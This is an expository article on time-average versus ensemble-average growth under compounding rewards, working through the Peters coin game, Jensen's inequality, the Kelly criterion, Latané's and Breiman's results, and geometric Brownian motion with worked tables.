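# Time-average and ensemble-average growth as objectives for repeated decisions with compounding rewards

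## Two averages of a reward that compounds

In many repeated decisions, each reward is a proportion of what the decision-maker has already accumulated, so the rewards compound. An investor who leaves everything in the market gains or loses a percentage of the whole, and an animal population multiplies by one factor in a good year and by a smaller factor in a bad one. When chance also plays a part, there are two sensible ways to calculate the average outcome, and one can show the accumulated reward growing while the other shows it shrinking.

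Suppose many people follow the same policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and each has their own luck. The ensemble average, or expected value, is their total wealth at a single date divided by the number of people, as that number grows without limit. The time-average growth rate is the rate at which one person's wealth grows over a very long run of rounds. A policy can have a very high ensemble average even though almost everyone who follows it goes broke.

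Expected value is a much older idea than time-average growth. *Ergodicity Economics*, a website of the London Mathematical Laboratory, traces the theory that people maximise expected wealth back to Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat in the 17th century. Physicists began to ask whether an average over many cases matches an average over time only in the 1870s, when Ludwig Boltzmann introduced the concept of ergodicity in his work on thermodynamics. According to the Santa Fe Institute, the physicist Ole Peters, who works there and at the London laboratory, has spent nearly twenty years applying the question to economics. Peters and his colleagues propose that a rational person maximises the growth rate of their own wealth over time. A number of decision theorists reject that proposal, but both sides accept the arithmetic behind it, which requires little more than school probability and one property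 of the logarithm.

### Sums and products

The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. A bet on a fair coin that wins $50 on heads and loses $40 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 40 = $5. If a very large number of people each toss once, their average gain will be close to $5, although no single toss pays that amount.

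The toss can be repeated in two ways. Under additive dynamics, each round adds a random amount that does not depend on current wealth, so the player gains $50 or loses $40 every time. Under multiplicative dynamics, each round multiplies wealth by a random factor, so the player gains 50% or loses 40% of whatever they have by then. For a player who starts with $100, the first toss is the same in both games, but later tosses differ. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, illustrate the difference with a millionaire and a pauper, who have the same chance of gaining $10,000 under additive dynamics and the same chance of gaining 1% under multiplicative dynamics.

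Write W_0 for wealth at the start, W_T for wealth after T rounds, and X for the growth factor of one round, the number by which that round multiplies wealth. Under multiplicative dynamics

W_T / W_0 = X_1 × X_2 × … × X_T.

The expected value of a product of random numbers can be far from its most probable value. Young (2009), in *Line element stretching*, a set of lecture notes on how stirring stretches a fluid, gives an extreme example in which a quantity starts at 1 and either doubles or vanishes in each round, with equal probability. After N rounds it is 2^N with probability 1/2^N, and zero otherwise. Its expected value is always 1, but its most probable value is zero. By contrast, the most probable sum of many random terms is close to the mean sum. Young suspects that this is why people have a feel for sums but find products confusing.

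The logarithm turns the one into the other. The natural logarithm of a number x, written ln x, is the power of e (about 2.718) that gives x. A growth factor of 1, which leaves wealth where it was, has a logarithm of 0; larger factors have positive logarithms and smaller ones negative. The useful property is that ln(a × b) = ln a + ln b. Applied to the product above and divided by the number of rounds, it gives

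(1/T) ln(W_T / W_0) = (1/T) (ln X_1 + ln X_2 + … + ln X_T).

The left side is the growth rate of this run, where a run is one history of the repeated decision as a single person experiences it. The right side is an ordinary average of T random numbers, to which many results from school probability apply.

### The coin game

The standard example is the percentage version of the coin toss, in which the player stakes all their wealth on every toss. Heads adds 50% to that wealth and tails takes away 40%, so X is either 1.5 or 0.6. A player who held some wealth back each time would fare differently. In *The infamous coin toss*, Peters recommends pausing a lecture after describing this bet to ask who would accept it, and reports that audiences split.

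Two rounds are enough to show the trouble. Starting wealth is 1.

| Tosses | Probability | Wealth after two rounds | Growth rate of that run, per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1/4 | 2.25 | +0.4055 |
| heads, tails | 1/4 | 0.90 | −0.0527 |
| tails, heads | 1/4 | 0.90 | −0.0527 |
| tails, tails | 1/4 | 0.36 | −0.5108 |

The mean of the four wealths is 4.41/4 = 1.1025, which is 1.05 squared, so expected wealth grows 5% a round. But only one of the four outcomes, two heads, leaves the player ahead. A head and a tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a 10% loss.

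Peters explains this by comparing two players who toss once each with one player who tosses twice. If the two players start with $100 each and one of them wins, they end with $150 and $60, an average of $105. If the single player starts with $100 and gets a head and then a tail, the $100 becomes $150 and then $90, because the 40% loss applies to the winnings as well as the original stake.

### Two growth rates

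The growth rate of expected wealth takes one step. Whatever a player holds when a round begins, the average of the two possible results is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 times as much. So expected wealth rises by a factor of 1.05 in every round, and after T rounds E[W_T/W_0] = 1.05^T, where E stands for expected value. The ensemble-average growth rate is

(1/T) ln E[W_T/W_0] = ln 1.05 = +0.0488 per round,

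the same for every T.

For the growth rate of a single run, let H be the number of heads in T tosses. The run ends at W_T/W_0 = 1.5^H × 0.6^(T−H), whatever the order of the tosses, and its growth rate is

(H/T) ln 1.5 + (1 − H/T) ln 0.6.

The only uncertain thing left in this expression is H/T, the share of heads. By the law of large numbers, that share closes in on one half as the tosses go on, with probability one. (There are sequences for which it fails, such as heads for ever, but together they have probability zero.) So the growth rate of the run closes in on

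g = (1/2) ln 1.5 + (1/2) ln 0.6 = (1/2) ln 0.9 = −0.0527 per round.

This is the time-average growth rate of the coin game, and it amounts to a loss of about 5.1% a round. Because the rate is negative, the wealth of any player who keeps playing tends to zero with probability one.

The law of large numbers applies to the proportion of heads, not the count. It is often stated too strongly, as in *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024), which uses the same coin and claims that both results will appear equally often. The count's typical distance from an even split grows with the number of tosses, from about 5 heads in 100 tosses to about 50 in 10,000. Each head in place of a tail multiplies final wealth by 1.5/0.6 = 2.5, so five extra heads multiply it by almost 98. A run's growth rate therefore settles down, but its wealth does not settle on any particular curve. Two players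 who have both played 100 rounds can easily be a thousandfold apart. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) likewise notes that luck decides any finite sequence of tosses, and that the downward trend becomes nearly certain to appear only as time passes.

### Mean against median

Wealth in this game depends only on the number of heads and increases with it, so the median run has equal numbers of heads and tails. After 100 rounds, median wealth is 0.9^50, or about 0.005 times the starting amount, while mean wealth is 1.05^100, or about 131.5 times the starting amount.

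| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 37.7% |
| 100 | 131.5 | 0.005 | 13.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | 0.014% |

The last column comes from the break-even share of heads, which is 55.75%. After 100 tosses a player needs at least 56 heads to be ahead, which happens 13.6% of the time with a fair coin. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, write that the chance of being ahead shrinks exponentially from 25% after two rounds. That is right about the long run, but the chance sometimes rises along the way. After three rounds it is back at one half, since two heads and a tail multiply the player's money by 1.35. The decline becomes steady only once there are enough tosses for the requirement of nearly 56% heads to matter.

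A few very rich runs raise the mean to 131.5, even though the middle run has lost more than 99% of its wealth. If the possible runs are grouped by their number of heads, each group adds to the mean its probability multiplied by its wealth. Beyond 50 heads, each extra head lowers the probability but multiplies wealth by 2.5, and the contributions grow until they peak at 72 heads. Fewer than one run in 500 has 65 heads or more, and these runs supply over nine-tenths of the mean. The 86% of runs that finish with less than they started with supply less than a thousandth of it.

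Farmer's *The Peters Paradox* attributes the effect to how fast the largest possible gain grows. This is loosely right, but the largest gain, from 100 heads in a row, is so improbable that it adds only 3 × 10⁻¹³ to the mean, even though it is about 4 × 10¹⁷ times the starting amount. Most of the mean comes from lucky runs whose gains are very large but which are still probable enough to contribute.

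Collins's *Ergodicity economics a primer* simulates this game with 10,000 players who each start with $100 and toss 100 times. Typical outcomes were close to the theory. The median player finished with $0.52, 86% finished below $100, and 54% had less than $1 left. The mean was $16,697, against an exact expected value of $13,150. One player held 70% of all the wealth in the simulation, $117,183,281, which is exactly what $100 becomes after 71 heads and 29 tails. Without that player, the mean drops to about $5,000. The chance of getting 71 or more heads in 100 tosses is about 1 in 62,000, so the sample of 10,000 included such a player only by luck, and a simulated mean in this game depends heavily on whether one appears.

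Young also warns in the notes against using a fitted bell curve to calculate quantities that depend on the far tail, such as the mean. The logarithm of wealth is a sum of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution comes to look like a bell curve. The fit is good near the centre, where the median is, but poor far out, where the runs that make up the mean are. In the coin game after 100 rounds, the fitted curve would put mean wealth at about 186 times the start, when the true figure is 131.5.

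### Where the logarithm goes

The gap between the two growth rates comes from the curvature of the logarithm. Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906, covers any function whose graph bends downward as the logarithm's does: the average of the function's values is never greater than the function of the average. For growth factors,

E[ln X] ≤ ln E[X],

with equality only when X does not vary. The picture is easy to draw. Mark the points on the logarithm curve above 0.6 and 1.5 and join them with a straight line. Halfway along, above 1.05, the line is at a height of −0.0527. The curve itself, above the same 1.05, is at +0.0488. The distance between them, 0.1015 per round, is what the fluctuations cost.

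Larger swings lower the growth rate that a person sees over a long time, even when the expected value stays the same. If the expected gain is 5% and the coin moves wealth by d on either side of it, the two growth factors are 1.05 + d and 1.05 − d. Their product is 1.1025 − d², and the time-average growth rate is half the logarithm of that. A coin that adds 15% or takes 5% has d = 0.10 and grows at +0.044 per round, almost as fast as its expected value. At +30% and −20%, the rate falls to +0.020. It reaches zero when d is about 0.32, a coin that adds 37% or takes 27%, and is negative for the game with +50% and −40%. Peters and Gell-Mann call this drop in long-run growth a subtle and realistic property of multiplicative repetition.

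Talk of averaging over people and averaging over time can obscure where the difference arises, because there is a way of averaging over people that gives the time-average answer. The last column of the two-round table has the growth rate of each of the four runs. Their average is (0.4055 − 0.0527 − 0.0527 − 0.5108)/4 = −0.0527, exactly g. The four wealths, averaged first, give 1.1025, and the growth rate of that is (1/2) ln 1.1025 = +0.0488. Both calculations use the same four runs with the same probabilities. One takes the logarithm of each run and then averages; the other averages and then takes the logarithm. In symbols, the average of the growth rates is

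(1/T) E[ln(W_T/W_0)] = E[ln X] = g,

and this holds for every T, even for a single toss. The growth rate of the average is (1/T) ln E[W_T/W_0] = ln E[X]. An average over a crowd goes wrong as a guide to one person's long-run growth only if it is the dollars that go into the average.

### The geometric mean

The same result can be stated without logarithms, using the geometric mean. The geometric mean of T growth factors is the T-th root of their product, which is the constant factor that would take wealth from W_0 to W_T in T steps. For 1.5 and 0.6, the geometric mean is √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.9487, while the arithmetic mean is 1.05. As the share of heads approaches one half, the geometric mean of the factors a player has met approaches the same 0.9487. This limit equals e^g, so it is the long-run growth factor of a single run. By Jensen's inequality, the geometric mean of positive numbers never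 exceeds their arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are equal.

The two outcomes need not be equally likely. If each round's factor is x1 with probability p or x2 with probability q, the product after N rounds has mean (p·x1 + q·x2)^N and most probable value (x1^p × x2^q)^N. Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes*, a teaching page, derives both by counting sequences, and lists incomes, rainfall and the sizes of rock fragments broken by a hammer among the quantities such products describe.

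In a problem Young sets for students, a broker offers a stock that doubles each year with probability 3/8 and halves with probability 5/8. The broker points out that the expected multiplier is 17/16, a gain of about 6% a year. The geometric mean is 2^(3/8) × (1/2)^(5/8), or 0.84, a loss of 16% a year. Young calculates that an investor who holds the stock for 30 years has about a one in nine chance of at least breaking even, and less than a one in 39 chance of doing as well as the broker's average.

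Biologists have long used the geometric mean for populations in changeable environments. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025) simulated populations that began with 100 individuals, with the arithmetic mean growth factor fixed at 1.005 and the good-year factor at 1.29. When good and bad years are equally common, the bad-year factor has to be 0.72, and the geometric mean is 0.964. Because the arithmetic mean was fixed, more frequent good years meant harsher bad ones. Once good years made up more than half of all years, almost every population died out, though a few exceptional runs kept the mean population growing. Populations with the same geometric mean had different chances of lasting 100 generations, because survival to a given date also depends on how widely the growth factors vary.

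### The same coin with fixed stakes

The conflict goes away under additive dynamics. Suppose the coin pays $50 or costs $40 on every toss regardless of wealth, and the player starts with $100 and can go into debt. After 100 rounds expected wealth is $100 + 100 × $5 = $600. The median run, with 50 heads and 50 tails, gains $2,500 and loses $2,000, so it also ends at $600. The player now needs only 45 heads to finish ahead, and has an 86.4% chance of getting at least that many. This and the 13.6% chance in the compounding game add up to 100% by coincidence.

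The same argument, without the logarithm, gives the long-run gain per round. This gain equals the share of heads times $50 minus the share of tails times $40, so it approaches $5 as both shares approach one half. The expected gain per round is also $5. A person who judges this game by its expected value is therefore judging it by the average gain per round they will approach if they play long enough.

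Peters and Gell-Mann plotted both versions of the game for the same sequence of heads and tails. With fixed stakes, the player's money rises along with its expected value, but with compounding stakes it decays while its expected value rises. They use the comparison to criticize a passage in a decision theory textbook by Chernoff and Moses, who advised repeating a game many times if its expected value is favourable, because the player's money is then bound to increase. That advice is sound for fixed stakes, but in the compounding game it leads almost every player who follows it to ruin.

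When stakes are tiny next to wealth, the choice of description hardly matters. For someone with $1 million, a gain of $50 and a loss of $40 are growth factors of 1.00005 and 0.99996. The logarithm is almost a straight line over so small a range, so the time-average growth rate is practically the expected gain of $5 divided by $1 million. Peters and Gell-Mann think the expected-value rule came to look so natural because it developed around dice games in which people bet insignificant amounts. The rule fails when a single round can change a large part of what the player owns.

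### Ergodicity

Informally, a quantity is ergodic when its average over a long time in one run equals its expected value, the average over many runs at one moment. Peters and Gell-Mann state explicitly that the expected value must also stay constant from one round to the next, since otherwise there is no single number for the time average to equal.

The coin on its own meets this test. If heads scores 1 and tails scores 0, the expected score is one half at every toss, and the average score along one endless sequence of tosses is also one half.

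Wealth fails the test for ergodicity in both games. With compounding stakes, its expected value goes from $100 to $105, $110.25 and $115.76, while any one player's wealth dwindles towards nothing. With fixed stakes, its expected value rises by $5 a round, to $105, $110 and $115, and the average of a player's wealth over the rounds so far drifts upward without settling. So wealth in the fixed-stake game is not ergodic, although casual accounts often call that game ergodic and the compounding game non-ergodic. Collins's simulation code uses the same labels.

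With fixed stakes, the gain in dollars passes the test: its expected value is $5 in every round, and its average along one run converges to $5. With compounding stakes, the gain in dollars scales with wealth and so fails the test, as wealth itself does. The change in the logarithm of wealth passes, with an expected value of −0.0527 in every round and an average that converges to the same value along almost any single run. Ergodicity economists call a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic an ergodicity transformation. For multiplicative dynamics, it is the logarithm.

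## How much to stake: the growth-optimal policy

A player who stakes everything on every toss of the coin game loses about 5% a round in the long run, but the rules don't oblige anyone to stake everything. Suppose the player stakes a fraction f of current wealth each time and keeps the rest in cash. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f, so the time-average growth rate depends on the stake:

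g(f) = (1/2) ln(1 + 0.5f) + (1/2) ln(1 − 0.4f) = (1/2) ln(1 + 0.1f − 0.2f²).

The expression inside the last logarithm is largest at f = 0.25, where it equals 1.0125. A player who stakes a quarter of their wealth on every toss therefore has a growth rate of g = 0.0062 per round, which doubles their wealth about every 112 rounds. With the same coin, the size of the stake determines whether a player's wealth grows or shrinks over the long run.

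| Stake f | Growth factors (heads, tails) | g per round | Mean wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds | Chance of being ahead after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.0625, 0.95 | +0.0047 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 82% |
| 0.25 | 1.125, 0.90 | +0.0062 | 3.46 | 1.86 | 69% |
| 0.50 | 1.25, 0.80 | 0 | 11.8 | 1.00 | 46% |
| 0.75 | 1.375, 0.70 | −0.0191 | 39.7 | 0.15 | 31% |
| 1 | 1.50, 0.60 | −0.0527 | 131.5 | 0.005 | 13.6% |

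Expected wealth after T rounds is (1 + 0.05f)^T times the starting amount. This always increases with f, so someone who maximises expected wealth stakes everything. But time-average growth falls back to zero at f = 0.5, where one head and one tail cancel (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), and is negative for any larger stake.

The growth rate in this game is symmetric around its peak, at a stake of 0.25. Wealth grows at the same rate with a stake of 0.375 as with a stake of 0.125, but the swings are about three times as large. So nobody who cares about growth has a reason to stake more than 0.25, though someone who dislikes swings may well want to stake less.

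### The general rule

For any repeated bet, let R be the return on the stake in one round, so that R = −1 means losing all of it. Then

W_T = W_0 × (1 + fR_1) × (1 + fR_2) × … × (1 + fR_T),

and if the returns are independent draws from one distribution, the law of large numbers gives g(f) = E[ln(1 + fR)]. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, confine f to between 0 and 1, which rules out borrowing, and prove that g is concave, meaning that its graph bends downward everywhere. The second derivative is −E[R²/(1 + fR)²], which is always negative. A concave function has at most one peak, and the stake at that peak is the growth-optimal or Kelly stake.

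The slope of g is E[R/(1 + fR)], the average return with each outcome weighted by 1/(1 + fR). At f = 0 every weight is 1, so the slope is the expected return. A small enough stake therefore increases growth whenever the expected return is positive, even in the coin game, which is ruinous at full stake. As f rises, the bad outcomes gain weight, because a player has less money after a loss and each further dollar lost is a larger share of it. Growth is highest when the weighted losses balance the weighted gains. For the coin this means 0.5/(1 + 0.5f) = 0.4/(1 − 0.4f), which again gives f = 0.25.

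When the edge is small, ln(1 + fR) is approximately fR − f²R²/2, which gives a growth rate that peaks close to f = mean/variance. The coin's return has mean 0.05 and variance 0.2025, so the formula gives a stake of 0.247. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this ratio is exact in continuous time, where stakes above 100%, financed by borrowing, also make sense. It also notes that for discrete bets the optimal stake approaches all of one's wealth as the edge becomes large.

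Someone who stakes too little on a favourable bet still gets richer, but more slowly. In the coin game, half the growth-optimal stake keeps three-quarters of the growth. If the fraction of wealth staked exceeds a critical value, which is 0.5 in this game, wealth tends to zero with probability one even though every bet has a positive expected return. Breiman (1961), in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, credits this observation to Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage.

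### Kelly's private wire

The rule is usually named after John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Laboratories. Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information, and had shown that suitable encoding lets people send messages at that rate almost without error. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) looked for a meaning the rate could have without encoding.

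Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games between equally matched teams before the bookmakers hear them, so that the gambler can still bet at even money. If the wire is perfect, the gambler bets everything and doubles the money each time. If each message is right only with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q, betting everything still maximises expected capital, but the gambler will sooner or later go broke. Betting a fraction f each time gives a growth rate, in logarithms to base 2, of

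q log(1 + f) + p log(1 − f),

which is largest at f = q − p. The maximum is 1 + p log p + q log q, and this is exactly Shannon's transmission rate for the wire. If messages are right 75% of the time, the wire carries 0.189 bits per game, the gambler should bet half of the bankroll, and the bankroll doubles on average 0.189 times per game, or about once every 5.3 games.

Kelly extended the result to events with many outcomes, such as horse races. When the bookmaker takes no cut, the growth-optimal gambler ignores the posted odds and divides the whole bankroll among the horses in proportion to their probabilities of winning, given the signal from the wire. If the odds are also fair, the growth rate again equals the transmission rate.

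When the track does take a cut, the gambler holds some money back, and the best policy can include bets that lose money on average. For example, three horses might have winning chances of 50%, 30% and 20% and return $2.40, $3.00 and $3.50 per dollar staked. Kelly's procedure keeps 80% of the bankroll in hand, puts 16.7% on the favourite and puts 3.3% on the second horse, although a dollar on the second horse returns only 90 cents on average. Including the second bet raises growth from 0.0141 to 0.0149 per race because it can pay out when the favourite loses.

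Kelly chose the logarithm because it turns compounding into addition, not because of how the gambler values money. He gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar each week but forbids him to reinvest the winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, because his winnings do not compound. Kelly also granted that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against having a fortune.

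The link between growth and information has since become a tool in statistics. Betting at even money on a coin that lands heads 75% of the time amounts to betting against the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and the bettor's growth rate measures how fast evidence accumulates against that hypothesis. In natural logarithms, the rate is 0.1308 per toss, which is the relative entropy (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the true coin and a fair one. For a hypothesis that allows many distributions, statisticians commonly use the smallest relative entropy to any of them. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *The optimal betting wealth growth rate*, prove that the best achievable growth rate can be lower than this minimum. They give the exact rate as a limit over longer and longer blocks of data, and show that it equals the minimum under a continuity condition.

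### Latané's coloured tickets

The economist Henry Latané reached the same criterion from portfolio management. In his doctoral thesis, *Rational Decision Making in Portfolio Management* (1957), he distinguished the investor's goal, to have as much as possible at the end, from a "subgoal" that can guide a choice before the outcome is known. As the subgoal, he proposed maximising the chance of ending up with more than any other specified portfolio would have given. His 1959 article took the idea to a wider audience.

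His example is a game in which a player must put all their wealth on tickets of one colour for every toss of a fair coin.

| Ticket | Heads | Tails | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Chance of being the best colour after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.50 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | almost nil |
| Blue | 2.25 | 0.50 | 1.375 | 1.061 | 1.0% |
| Green | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.146 | 98.8% |
| Black | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.015 | 1.015 | 0.2% |

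Blue has the highest expected value, and after 100 tosses its mean wealth is almost 14,000 times that of green. But green finishes ahead of blue unless at least 62 of the 100 tosses are heads, an outcome with probability 0.0105. The median green player turns a dollar into about $800,000, while the median blue player ends with about $360. Latané proved that as the number of rounds grows, the portfolio with the highest geometric mean is almost certain to be worth more than any other.

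In the same game, the number of rounds matters a great deal. After three tosses, green is never the best colour. Black wins with no heads or one, blue with two, and red with three.

### What Breiman proved

Kelly compared the growth-optimal gambler only with gamblers who always stake the same fractions, and left open whether a policy that reacts to past results could do better. The probabilist Leo Breiman settled this question in his 1961 paper. He considered a bet with finitely many outcomes, repeated independently at fixed odds and without borrowing, and allowed policies to use the whole history of results.

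Let W* be wealth under the policy that maximises expected log wealth, and W wealth under any competing policy. Breiman proved that the ratio W/W* always converges to a finite limit whose expected value is at most 1. The competitor's shortfall in each round is the amount by which its expected log growth falls below the maximum. If the shortfalls sum to infinity, W*/W grows without bound with probability one. This happens with any constant stake other than the best one, because its shortfall is the same in every round. A player who stakes badly for ten rounds and then switches to the best stake has a finite total shortfall and stays behind by only a fixed factor.

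The proof starts with a single round, in which the log-optimal bet multiplies wealth by V* and a competing bet multiplies it by V. Moving a tiny share of wealth from the optimal bet to the competing one cannot raise expected log wealth, because the optimal bet already maximises it. The change is proportional to E[V/V*] − 1, so E[V/V*] is at most 1. The expected next value of W/W* therefore never exceeds its present value, and since the ratio is also non-negative, it converges by a standard theorem of probability. Breiman then showed that the logarithm of W*/W stays within a finite distance of the accumulated shortfall whenever either remains finite, so if one diverges, the other must too.

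In the coin game, let W be the wealth of a player who stakes everything on each flip, and W* the wealth of one who stakes a quarter of their wealth on the same flips. Heads multiplies the ratio W/W* by 1.5/1.125 = 4/3, and tails multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. These factors average 1, so the expected ratio never changes. But a head and a tail together multiply the ratio by 8/9, so it shrinks towards zero in almost every run.

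Breiman's other main result is about the time needed to reach a target. For a favourable game, the log-optimal policy minimises the expected number of rounds as the target recedes, and the expected delay under any other policy approaches

(sum of that policy's expected shortfalls) / g*,

where g* is the maximum growth rate. Ten rounds of staking everything in the coin game cost a shortfall of 0.0589 each. Dividing the total of 0.589 by 0.0062 gives a delay of about 95 rounds for any distant target, even if the player stakes perfectly from then on.

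The proof uses an identity due to the statistician Abraham Wald, that the expected log wealth when play stops equals the growth per round times the expected number of rounds. Both players' log wealth at that point is the logarithm of the target plus a small overshoot. If the overshoots have the same distribution, they cancel, and only the shortfalls remain. For this, Breiman requires that the possible log growth factors of the optimal policy are not all whole-number multiples of one number. The coin game meets this condition, since its factors at the optimum are 9/8 and 9/10, and no nonzero integer power of 9/8 equals an integer power of 9/10.

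These results concern the long run. Breiman found that a different policy maximises the chance of reaching a fixed sum in a fixed number of tosses, although the log-optimal policy's chance approaches the maximum as the number of tosses grows. He could not find the policy that reaches a nearby target fastest, but conjectured that it is to stake the log-optimal fraction until the target is close, then bet just enough to reach it with one win.

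The growth-optimal stake can also take many tosses to get ahead. After 100 tosses of the coin game, a player who stakes a quarter of their wealth each time is ahead of one who stakes everything unless 59 or more tosses were heads, which has a 4.4% chance. The same player needs about 3,500 tosses to have a 95% chance of being ahead of one who stakes an eighth. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, published in 1993, argues that the time needed is long for risky ventures and undiversified speculation, and moderate when risk is low.

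### One round at a time

Maximising expected log wealth requires no planning ahead if the rounds are independent. Round t adds ln(1 + f_tR_t) to log wealth, where f_t is the stake. Each stake affects only its own term, and the best stake doesn't depend on the player's current wealth. Maximising the expected value of each term therefore maximises the expected total.

Ferguson, in *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games*, proves that maximising expected log wealth one round at a time remains optimal for expected log final wealth even when the chance of winning changes between rounds or the bettor learns along the way. The proof works backward from the last round. Earlier stakes don't affect how much the best final bet adds to expected log wealth, so the second-to-last round can be treated as the last, and so on. In one of his examples, the bettor gets even money on a coin whose probability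 of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first stake is zero, because the chance of winning is one half. After one win the estimate rises to 2/3 and the stake to a third of wealth; after one loss the bettor stakes nothing. Someone who wants to maximise expected wealth has to look ahead in this game, because a larger first stake leaves more money after a win, when the next bet is favourable. With two rounds to play, staking everything on the first toss gives an expected 4/3 of the starting amount, while staking nothing gives 7/6.

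The rule therefore doesn't require returns to be independent. Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, proved that maximising expected log return in each round, given everything known so far, is optimal in the long run whatever the distribution of returns. (They took this as a sign that the logarithm is more fundamental than other utility functions, whereas the economist Paul Samuelson saw it as one among many.) When returns are dependent, however, a constant stake may no longer be best. Hakobyan and Lototsky describe an even-money coin that wins 75% of the time overall, but with probability 17/24 after a win and 7/8 after a loss. The best constant stake is 0.5 of wealth, which gives a growth rate of 0.131 per round. Staking 0.42 after a win and 0.75 after a loss raises the rate to 0.146.

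The rule can fail when a choice in one round changes the opportunities in later rounds. Trading costs have this effect because the cost of moving to a new portfolio depends on the one the investor already holds. Suppose switching to a better investment costs 3% of wealth at once and adds 1% a round from then on. An investor who looks only one round ahead never switches, although the switch would recover its cost within four rounds.

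Iyengar and Cover (2000), in *Growth Optimal Investment in Horse Race Markets with Costs*, found a special case in which the rule still holds. In their market, one asset pays off in each round and all the others become worthless, so anyone who held some of the winner starts the next round with all their wealth in it, whatever the rest of their portfolio was. With three equally likely winners that pay six for one, and a 20% cost on each purchase and sale, the optimal investor holds 3/7 in the last winner and 2/7 in each of the others, compared with a third in each without costs. Growth drops from 1 doubling per round to 0.61. They point out that their proof does not carry over to general markets, where the portfolio at the start of a round depends on earlier decisions.

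### How rough the path is

The growth rate g does not measure how much log wealth fluctuates around its trend. Hakobyan and Lototsky measure this with the asymptotic variance, v(f) = Var[ln(1 + fR)], the variance of one round's log growth, and prove that it always increases with the stake. By the central limit theorem, log wealth after T rounds is roughly Tg, with a standard deviation of √(Tv). Raising the stake toward the growth-optimal level therefore increases both growth and variance, and raising it further reduces growth while variance keeps increasing.

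Their example is Kelly's gambler, who has a 75% chance of winning at even money. The growth-optimal stake is 0.5 of wealth. For a lower-risk alternative, they maximise g − v, the growth rate minus the variance, and the best stake falls to about 0.198.

| | Stake 0.5 | Stake 0.198 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate g per round | 0.1308 | 0.0805 |
| Variance v per round | 0.2263 | 0.0303 |
| Chance of being behind after 10 rounds | 22% | 8% |
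| Median wealth after 100 rounds | about 480,000 | about 3,100 |
| Range of the middle two-thirds of runs after 100 rounds | 4,100 to 56 million | 550 to 18,000 |

The cautious stake is 60% smaller and reduces growth by 38% and variance by 87%. Hakobyan and Lototsky put the reductions in stake and growth at about 30% each, but their formulas give the larger figures. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the weight of the penalty, which they set to 1 for illustration. A lighter penalty would give a stake closer to 0.5. Many bettors stake less than the growth-optimal fraction, partly because they never know the odds exactly.

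When the edge is weak, wealth fluctuates far more relative to its trend. In the coin game at f = 0.25, the standard deviation of one round's log growth is 0.112, which is 18 times the growth rate of 0.0062. The trend grows in proportion to T and the typical deviation only to √T, so the trend takes about 320 rounds to equal the typical deviation, and even then about one run in six is below where it started. With the 75% coin, the trend equals the typical deviation after 13 rounds. The time to reach a target also varies widely. The growth-optimal player of the coin game needs 741 rounds on average to multiply wealth a hundredfold, with a standard deviation of roughly 490.

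## Geometric Brownian motion and the growth rate in closed form

Geometric Brownian motion is the standard model for quantities like share prices, which change thousands of times a day by tiny percentages that can't be listed in advance. Wealth in the coin game, by contrast, changes once a round by one of two known factors. Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, recommend the model for systems strongly affected by relative fluctuations, such as stock prices and populations. It has two constants, the drift mu and the volatility sigma. Expected wealth grows at the rate mu, while a single path grows in the long run at mu − sigma²/2.

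### Many small percentage changes

Geometric Brownian motion is the limit of a coin game with very small, very frequent bets. A year has n steps of length h = 1/n, and in each step a fair coin flip multiplies wealth by either 1 + mu·h + sigma√h or 1 + mu·h − sigma√h. The swing has to shrink in proportion to √h because the variances of independent steps add. Each step has variance sigma²h, so the n steps have a total variance of sigma² for any n.

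Expected wealth grows by a factor of 1 + mu·h in each step, so over a year it grows by a factor of (1 + mu/n)^n, which approaches e^mu as n increases. In a single run, a rise and a fall together multiply wealth by (1 + mu·h)² − sigma²h. The growth per step is half the logarithm of that product, which is close to mu·h − sigma²h/2 for small steps. Over the n steps of a year, this adds up to mu − sigma²/2.

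With a drift of 5% and a volatility of 20% a year, the limit is already close at one step a month.

| Steps per year | Growth factors | Growth rate of expected wealth | Time-average growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25, 0.85 | 0.0488 | 0.0303 |
| 12 | 1.0619, 0.9464 | 0.0499 | 0.0300 |
| 252 | 1.0128, 0.9876 | 0.0500 | 0.0300 |
| limit | | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The missing two percentage points are lost to the swings, as in the coin game. With 252 trading days in a year, the daily swing is 1.26%. A rise and a fall of that size together reduce wealth by the square of the swing, about 0.016%, or 0.008% a day. Over 252 days that adds up to 2%. Halving the length of each step halves the loss per step but doubles the number of steps, so the yearly total stays at sigma²/2.

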